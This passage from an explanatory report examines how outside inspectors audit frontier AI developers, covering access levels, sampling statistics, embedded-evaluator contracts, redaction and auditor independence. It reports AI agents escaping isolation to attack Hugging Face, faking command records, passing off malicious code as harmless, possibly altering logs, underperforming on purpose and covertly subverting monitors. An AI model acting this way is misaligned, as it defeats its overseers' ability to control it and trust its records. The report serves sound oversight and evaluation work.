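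Audits at every level go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that an agent has no route to the internet would lapse as soon as an engineer connected the agent to the internet.

### Does deeper access make a better audit?

Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors benefit from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power, measured by the size of the probe. They recorded how well the best probe did with each combination. Combinations that do equally well form a curve, which shows how much of one resource makes up for a lack of another.

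One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. The researchers built 1,650 small models and found that more queries and larger probes helped more than access to the models' internals. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to internals was decisive in this task, and the layers closest to the input helped most, probably because they reveal which input the model received. The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer helped a lot, and further layers added little. When the lies were of a kind absent from the probe's training data, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help.

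A regulator that can't inspect a model's internals may be able to compensate with extra queries when it checks for discrimination. Extra queries probably won't be enough when the regulator suspects the company of tampering with the answers, which is when the company has the strongest reason to refuse access to the internals.

These were laboratory audits, and most of the models were tiny. The probes were trained on examples that the researchers had already labelled as honest or dishonest, which a real auditor often won't have. The experiments also left out logs and documents, although Goyal and colleagues say others could add them. For many claims about internal safety work, more queries to a model may not make up for a lack of other access. For example, no number of queries will reveal whether an engineer phoned her manager.

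### Access like an employee's

METR has asked for much more than the right to query a model. In October 2026 it proposed a method for alignment assessments, which try to find out whether a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. According to Mother Jones, the method is meant to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Ideally, outside researchers would have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

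Inspectors would need access to the training code to run experiments. Suppose an agent cheats whenever its task is impossible. A researcher with only the transcripts can describe the cheating, but one with the training code can change the rewards, retrain the model and see whether the cheating disappears. METR's earlier advice on investigating incidents was similar. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes it as reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

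OpenAI says the METR assessment it has agreed to is narrower than the proposal. In a footnote quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company says the proposal "envisions a broad survey of misalignment".

Tying evaluators' access to employees' access makes it hard for a company to argue that the access is impossible to arrange, because its own staff already have it. But any limits on the staff then apply to evaluators too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had carried out most of it, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. Even under METR's October standard, the investigators might not have been able to question the prototype.

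### Checking whether incidents were escalated

Suppose a developer claims that it escalated its serious incidents properly last year. The inspector first needs a definition of "properly" that the company could fail to meet. She might require that, within 24 hours, each incident reached somebody with the authority to stop the agents.

She asks for the list of serious incidents, has a computer pick 59 of them at random, and follows each one through the tickets and messages. She finds no lapse. If 5 per cent of the records on the list contained a lapse, the chance of drawing 59 clean ones would be

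0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or slightly less than 5 per cent. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the lapse rate is below 5 per cent. This is the exact version of the rule of three, and with 58 records she would just miss the mark. If one of the 59 contained a lapse, she could say only that the rate was below about 8 per cent.

The work takes her six weeks at half a day per record. She would need 299 clean records and about seven months to show that the rate is below 1 per cent.

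But this conclusion covers only the incidents on the list, and the list may be incomplete. Suppose it contains 400 incidents, all handled correctly, and engineers closed another 100 as routine bugs, like the engineer in the earlier example who changed the password and told nobody else. The true lapse rate is then 20 per cent, but every incident the inspector samples was handled correctly. This kind of omission is likely, because an incident often gets onto such a list only when somebody escalates it, so the list leaves out the lapses she is looking for.

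She can test for this by starting from raw records that the incident team doesn't control, such as monitoring alerts, password changes and server outages. She picks events at random, decides for herself which were serious, and checks whether those are on the list. If she checks 59 serious events and all are listed, fewer than 5 per cent of such events are likely to be missing. Even if every missing incident were a lapse, the overall lapse rate would be below 10 per cent. She can be only about 90 per cent confident in this combined figure, because either sample could be unrepresentative.

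An inspector needs to search the raw logs herself, because if the company's staff choose the alerts for her, she is still relying on their word. Even then, she won't find an incident that set off no alert and left no other trace. AI agents may also alter the records. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what their systems do as carefully as they protect critical security infrastructure.

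An inspector also has to understand what she reads. OpenAI's staff responded promptly to the alert of June 27, so an inspector with a checklist might mark the response as satisfactory. She would record a lapse only if she understood why it mattered that supposedly isolated agents were leaving each other notes.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can do with logs and interviews. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to work at OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July. They ended up working there for six, as OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had put the data together and pointed out what was missing.

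They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI beforehand, nearly all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together and hid their actions. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times.

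On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting transcripts that mentioned the board's location on the server, and supplied nearly 1,200. To check the new set for completeness, the team drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the set covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

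No human team could have read all this in the time available. METR says many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens (word fragments). If the average were two million tokens (about 1.5 million words), a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

The team therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large part of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details,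 wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators caught some of these errors by checking samples by hand, but they expect others remain, and they could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

The investigators disclosed other things they couldn't establish. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of at least one of their own commands. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to notice. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents had also gained administrator rights on its server, so they could have altered the board first. The investigators thought this unlikely.

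The agreed scope left the largest gap. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well it had conducted its own investigation, or whether its planned repairs would work. They also left out three questions from METR's earlier advice: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation of the attack. It revealed much about the agents but hardly anything about whether people at OpenAI had properly escalated the warnings in May and June.

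Still, the investigators learned far more than they could have by querying a model. They lacked even AL1's black-box access to the main prototype, but they could reconstruct how hundreds of agents had organised an attack. METR also credits OpenAI with bringing in outsiders before its own inquiry had finished and answering questions during a very busy period.

### What remains difficult with full access

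An inspector with access comparable to an employee's also has as much to read as an employee. In October 2026 Anthropic announced such access for a team of six from METR. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responded in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In his experience, auditors of large organisations find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

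Krell's criticism is too harsh on random sampling, because 59 records support the same conclusion at a company with 500 incidents as at one with 50,000. It does apply when auditors check whatever they have time for and then draw conclusions about the whole company. But random samples are bad at finding a single terrible event. If one record in 10,000 describes an agent that copied itself to an outside server, a sample of 59 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. To find that record, an inspector has to search all 10,000, which for now means relying on AI agents that make the kinds of mistakes the METR team found.

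The inspector also needs expertise that few people have. Even the METR team, who study AI agents for a living, at first thought the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that trying to evaluate several agents together is "a mess" and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex.

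The hardest problem is that nobody has a reliable test of whether an advanced model is safe. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is difficult to generalise from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. A post on Redwood's blog argues that good results in an alignment assessment are reassuring only if the assessment would have caught the model had it been misaligned. This requires that the model cannot evade detection and that training has not hidden the bad behaviour without removing it. Neither is certain, and Astra, as mentioned above, can underperform on purpose. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

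Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and that the developer's tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would expose a dangerous model nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If they would expose it only three times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 7 per cent. An inspector with full access can confirm that the developer ran the tests, reported them honestly and acted on the results. But she can't tell which detection rate is correct, and neither can the developer's own researchers, who depend on much the same tests.

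## What access have developers granted, and who controls what is published?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to take in embedded evaluators and give them roughly the access that an employee has. On September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and offered "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Both companies also promised to let evaluators decide what they publish. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

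What an employee can see depends on the job. A recruiter can't open the training code, and few engineers read the board's papers. METR's October wording, access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, is easier to hold a company to. But nearly everyone at a company can search its internal chat and ask colleagues what happened, so it seems fair to read the pledges as including at least that much access.

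The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies to less. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary, one-page document at the end of September. Trump calls it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's summary of what it agreed to as "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord has no rules on how the evaluations should work, so a company could arguably comply by inviting one outside firm for a week.

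OpenAI had published a more detailed plan on September 22. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted outsiders to test its safeguards and check its safety cases, including whether staff had followed the conditions in them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists two further areas, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. It also mentions a principle that access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Proportionate access could be as broad as an employee's or much narrower.

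Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter the same month. They want independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### Who gets the last word on a report

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for much more control than their promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

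Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

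Anthropic's rule for new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because an evaluator that needs approval to publish doesn't control its own report. A trial period is understandable when a company is giving people it doesn't know access to its most valuable code. But the public doesn't know the new evaluator either, and can't easily tell from an approved report whether the evaluator is willing to criticise the company.

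The companies mainly worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Security is another concern. OpenAI disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside organisations. This is an argument for running such tests on the company's own premises, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from those premises.

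A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that trade secrets and safety information can overlap, which leads to arguments. Redacting the secrets can then also remove information about safety. Model architectures, which Anthropic's employees are not allowed to discuss with METR, are one example of this overlap.

### What the contracts provide

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, which also has other dealings with Anthropic. When Anthropic named Faculty in September, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. The access Anthropic announced for METR in October, described above, is better defined. METR has since published a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report raised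 concerns in the field, where some people are calling for new regulation.

OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four organisations on November 16, the day California sued it, in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

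The table compares these agreements with Faculty's. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length. "Not reported" means that a term appears in neither those quotations nor the press coverage.

| | Faculty (Anthropic) | Apollo (OpenAI) | METR (OpenAI) | Transluce (OpenAI) | Goodfire (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Not reported | Could models secretly subvert OpenAI's controls, and would anyone notice? | How do models misbehave in one large training run? A second study, of monitoring, is not yet final | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What goes wrong inside models during training? |
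| Team and duration | Not reported | Six people, four months | Not reported | Team size not reported; six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Models and records | Not settled in September | Selected public and unreleased models, code, training data, monitoring records | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access", undefined |
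| Who picks the interviewees? | Not reported | OpenAI, though Apollo can ask for others | Not reported | OpenAI approves them | Not reported |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
| Right to publish | Not settled in September; Anthropic reserves approval of new evaluators' reports | Two reports | Yes, after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's staff |
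| Redaction | Not reported | OpenAI can request it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI removes confidential information | OpenAI can request it; Transluce can say if it affected the conclusions | OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Attestation | Not reported | Needed for what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI says a process exists; details not reported | OpenAI says a process exists; details not reported | OpenAI says a process exists; details not reported |

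Apollo will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training didn't encourage models to subvert its controls, that demanding tests don't provoke models to try, that models haven't tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. To check the third claim, Apollo will need records of what the models did during that use.

Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Such limits can determine what an assessor finds. For example, an assessor examining OpenAI's agents for an agreed period starting on June 1, 2026 would have missed the first notes on the message board. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or "technical infeasibility", a phrase Mother Jones'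 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes from Apollo's announcement.

METR has more freedom within a narrower scope. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities for investigating it and change its searches and experiments as it learns. This flexibility matters when nobody knows beforehand what the misbehaviour will look like.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the fullest published terms. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee.

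### What a reader can know under each rule

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to get written approval before publishing, which OpenAI used to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. In one excerpt, anything a tester produced with a model still unreleased at the time of publication counted as OpenAI's confidential information. The terms of the contract were also confidential.

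Testers have published under agreements that require the developer's approval of the text. METR (2025), for example, reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become, and disclosed in its post that a nondisclosure agreement required it to give OpenAI the text for review and approval. When no report appears, however, readers can't tell whether a test went well, went badly or never happened.

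In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for about three weeks to test the system that monitors its agents. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed the most worrying findings from the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

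The November rules let readers see more of what is missing. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitors would miss a certain kind of sabotage, and OpenAI asks it to remove the test results behind this conclusion. Apollo can still publish the conclusion and explain how the missing evidence limits readers' ability to assess it. Readers would have to trust the conclusion without seeing the results, but this is still far better than a report that leaves out the problem and gives no sign that anything was removed.

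Transluce can't publish any of its findings on internal-only models, which are the models outsiders know least about. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is a real gain for the committee, which gets most of its information from the company's managers. The public can benefit only if the committee acts on the findings.

OpenAI's September principles also give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. The delay is sensible if the problem is a way around the company's monitors, since an early report would help attackers. But readers learn about the problem only after the company says it is fixed, and the assessor may not have checked the fix. METR and Redwood, for example, hadn't verified the fixes OpenAI made after the summer pilot.

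An evaluator may also hold back even when no rule requires it. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood disclosed that OpenAI had redacted non-public information and that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. To their credit, they also said they had worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this worry had influenced what they chose to write and redact. Readers can't tell what they would have written otherwise.

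### Why a company might publish bad results voluntarily

A company that is allowed to withhold a result may still publish it, because people may draw their own conclusions from its silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this idea, now known as the unraveling argument, in 1981.

Suppose an assessor gives every developer a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. A developer can publish or withhold its score but can't change it, and everyone knows the score exists. If nobody published, readers would assume an average score of 50, so every developer with more than 50 would want to publish. Readers would then infer that the remaining developers had scored below 50, with an average of 25, so those with more than 25 would publish too. The assumed average would keep halving until only the lowest-scoring developer had nothing to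 gain from publishing.

This works only if readers know there is something to withhold and have no innocent explanation for the silence. If it worked for AI assessments, redaction rights would hardly matter, because using them to hide a bad result would look at least as bad as the result.

Suppose instead that only half of the developers have been assessed and that readers can't tell which ones. A silent developer might then have no score to publish. Readers would assume a score of about 41 for every silent developer, and the two-fifths of assessed developers with lower scores would stay silent, since readers couldn't distinguish them from the unassessed ones. For example, among 1,000 developers, the 500 without an assessment would have averaged 50 if tested. About 207 of the other 500 scored below 41, and their average is about 21. All 707 silent developers therefore average about 41, so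 readers' assumption is correct on average and no developer with a lower score gains by publishing.

The 2025 contracts allowed this kind of hiding, because readers often couldn't know that a test had taken place. Announcing an assessment beforehand, as OpenAI did in November, makes hiding the results harder, because people will ask about Apollo's two reports if they don't appear.

Trade secrets also weaken the argument, because when OpenAI removes a paragraph, readers can't tell whether it described a failure or a valuable training method. The more often companies redact for good commercial reasons, the less a redaction suggests that they are hiding something bad. As a result, a dishonest company will look much better than it deserves, while an honest company with many secrets will look slightly worse.

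OpenAI and Transluce agreed before the tests began not to publish results for internal-only models. The agreement covers good results as well as bad ones, so readers can't treat the lack of published results as evidence that these models behaved badly. In exchange, OpenAI gives up the chance to show that they behave well.

### When OpenAI won't confirm what its staff said

Apollo can't publish information based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides an attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

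Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend in October, and Apollo can't find the relevant logs, so it asks OpenAI to confirm the outage. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can report it as a fact. If not, Apollo might write that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring, and that Apollo is therefore less sure that the company would have detected subversion. The unraveling argument ought to apply here because readers would see the refusal, and a company that expects them to assume the worst has a reason to confirm anything harmless.

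But what readers can infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless statements. Suppose Apollo asks it to confirm 100 statements, of which 10 are damaging. OpenAI refuses to confirm 8 of the damaging ones, and 5 of the other 90 because they would reveal trade secrets. Then 8 of 13 refusals, or 62 per cent, conceal something damaging. If cautious lawyers instead refuse to confirm 36 of the harmless statements, the share falls to 8 of 44, or 18 per cent. Readers already expected 10 per cent of the statements to be damaging, so they learn little from a refusal.

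OpenAI's lawyers may well be cautious, because a formal confirmation that a monitor was off could become evidence in California's pending suit. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and on which subjects. If OpenAI confirmed 95 out of 100 statements, it would be harder to attribute the other five to general caution.

The rule also covers only what Apollo hears. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though it says assessors can ask to speak to other people. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who wants to mention the monitor in private would therefore first have to let OpenAI know she is talking, and after the October dismissals she may decide not to. Apollo then doesn't ask for an attestation, so OpenAI has no request to refuse and the published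 report shows no gap.

Even an employee on the list takes a risk, because a request to confirm something shows OpenAI that somebody mentioned it. Evidence from the logs would protect her, but only if the logs fall within the agreed period.

### Less than OpenAI promised

The November agreements don't provide employee-like access, as Transluce says of its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. Slack might matter even more for judging how OpenAI handles warnings. If engineers discuss an odd alert there and decide to ignore it, the incident records may contain nothing about it.

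The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October see the agreements as a retreat. Tomek Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. All three are in a dispute with the company, but comparing the pledge with the published terms supports their view. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's announcement mentions its White House Accord commitments but not Altman's pledge.

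His more serious objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's plan in September included such a check, at least for the conditions in its safety cases. Transluce will see some safety case documents, and Apollo will see which behaviours the monitors flagged, so either might come across a broken rule. But neither will check, for example, whether staff escalated alerts to someone who could stop the agents. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example, but its agreement does not include this.

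Mother Jones argues that in an independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate, or set different terms for each assessor. The objection to different terms is weaker. Identical access would make little sense because Goodfire needs to see inside a model, while Transluce needs test results. Goodfire's work does seem closer to consulting than oversight, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may make the models safer, but outsiders will probably learn less from it.

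OpenAI notes that there are no agreed standards for embedded assessments yet, and says it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. The Apollo agreement fits that description, since it covers training data and intermediate versions of unreleased models. A year earlier, by its own account, OpenAI gave testers access by default only to models and information meant for release, and gave them more when an evaluation required it.

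Some critics also welcome the pilots. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, calls METR's assignment extremely narrow but considers the agreements reasonable collaborations and a good first step, if broader ones follow. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible organisations though nobody forced it to. The accord and the lawsuit put some pressure on OpenAI, but neither required it to let six people from Apollo work inside the company for four months.

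Transluce's first pilot should end around mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a roughly eight-week assessment, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. This assessment would come closer than the pilot to checking whether OpenAI acts on its own evidence. They have not yet settled the details.

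## Who should choose, pay and bind the inspectors?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the outsiders who now examine them, and Anthropic also pays one of them. An inspector who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the company that awards it.

Suppose an inspection firm finds a serious flaw at a developer whose contract should bring the firm $20 million in future profit. If reporting the flaw raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the firm an expected $6 million. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a 10 per cent chance that the flaw comes out later and ruins its reputation. Keeping quiet is then more profitable unless that reputation is worth more than $60 million. The firm can also protect the contract without lying, by running one test fewer or accepting a manager's explanation that it would normally have checked.

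This calculation changes if somebody other than the developer awards the contract, because honesty then no longer costs the inspector $6 million. It also changes if a second inspector rechecks some of the first one's work. If she rechecks a fifth of it and always recognises the flaw when she sees it, the chance of exposure rises from 10 to 28 per cent, and a reputation worth about $21 million is enough to keep the first inspector honest.

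*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it as a consultant, and overlooked signs of fraud. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue. But the partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did.

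### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, belongs to Accenture. Each company is expected to invest $1 billion or more in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's September 18 announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide.

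Accenture, Faculty's parent company, therefore earns money when businesses trust Claude. A damning report from Faculty could reduce Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic never threatened to end the evaluation contract.

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a frontier developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make the evaluator's pay depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. That rule is reasonable, though it would also keep a large competitor out of a field in which several of the signatories run organisations, including the chief executives of Transluce and FAR.AI.

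Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI. It also says the work is too urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. The arrangement isn't exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. These are good reasons to start quickly, but none of them addresses the business the two companies already do together.

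A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could well meet this test. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But by that measure Andersen did not depend on Enron either. The forum's condition is stricter because it covers any significant business between the two companies, however small a share of the evaluator's income.

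### Evaluators who live on donations

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It depends on donations. Its earlier donors include the Audacious Project, a philanthropic collaboration run from TED, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has in the past accepted computing credits from AI companies for its research, according to an older statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

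Critics think the donations themselves are a problem. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to much of the field. It describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of the evaluation group Guidelight was previously a policy adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at a charity connected with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety.

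Bak-Coleman applies METR's own conflict-of-interest test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine the same connections around BP and Shell. He expects some to reply that donors have given away their shares and former employees have sold theirs, but he is concerned with whether the public can trust the structure, whatever the individuals intend.

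The connections are real, and evaluators should disclose them. But Bak-Coleman doesn't give an example of a donor changing a finding, and a donor has less chance to do so than a client who renews a contract after reading each report. Banning people with past ties would exclude most of those who know how frontier models work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder rule, a cooling-off period before anyone moves from a developer to an auditor or back.

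METR refuses payment but still depends on developers for access. An evaluator that specialises in unreleased models can't do its work without an invitation, so losing access may hurt it as much as losing a contract would hurt Accenture. The METR and Redwood team wrote that fear of deterring future invitations had influenced their report on the Hugging Face attack.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of what it invests in general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract. But it could stop contributing unless a law required it to continue, and it would still control the assessor's access.

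### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on these remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half of the plants, selected at random, were audited under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants soon afterward. In the second year, auditors whose readings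 matched these back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the most prominent air pollutant, but 59 per cent actually did. A regulator who believed the reports would have missed almost nine in ten offenders. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that some auditors made up their readings.

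Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only at the plants with the new rules, so the difference came mainly from the incentives rather than the honesty of individual auditors.

The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest effect that came mostly from the worst polluters. This result is important because many studies of auditing measure only whether the reports become more accurate. It suggests that companies change what they do when they expect an honest report to reach someone who can punish them.

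The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. An AI regulator that copied only one of them might see a much smaller improvement.

Random assignment works well when there are hundreds of plants and a large supply of auditors. AI has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers and not many more teams able to inspect them. A lottery among four teams would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But each team would inspect the same developers again every few years, and might want to stay on good terms with all of them.

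Back-checks are harder to copy, because nobody has an instrument that measures how safe a model is, so two honest teams could test the same model and disagree. Inspectors' work on records is easier to check. Suppose an inspector samples 59 incident records, as in the earlier example, and reports that the company handled all of them properly, although six contain a lapse. If a second inspector rereads 12 of the 59 at random, she has about a 76 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the six, and the first inspector would face that risk at every audit.

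The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and the auditors knew the legal limits. A frontier developer can decline an evaluation, and evaluators often have no agreed limit to compare their results with. Paying evaluators centrally would do little to change either.

### Inspectors whom the company can't send away

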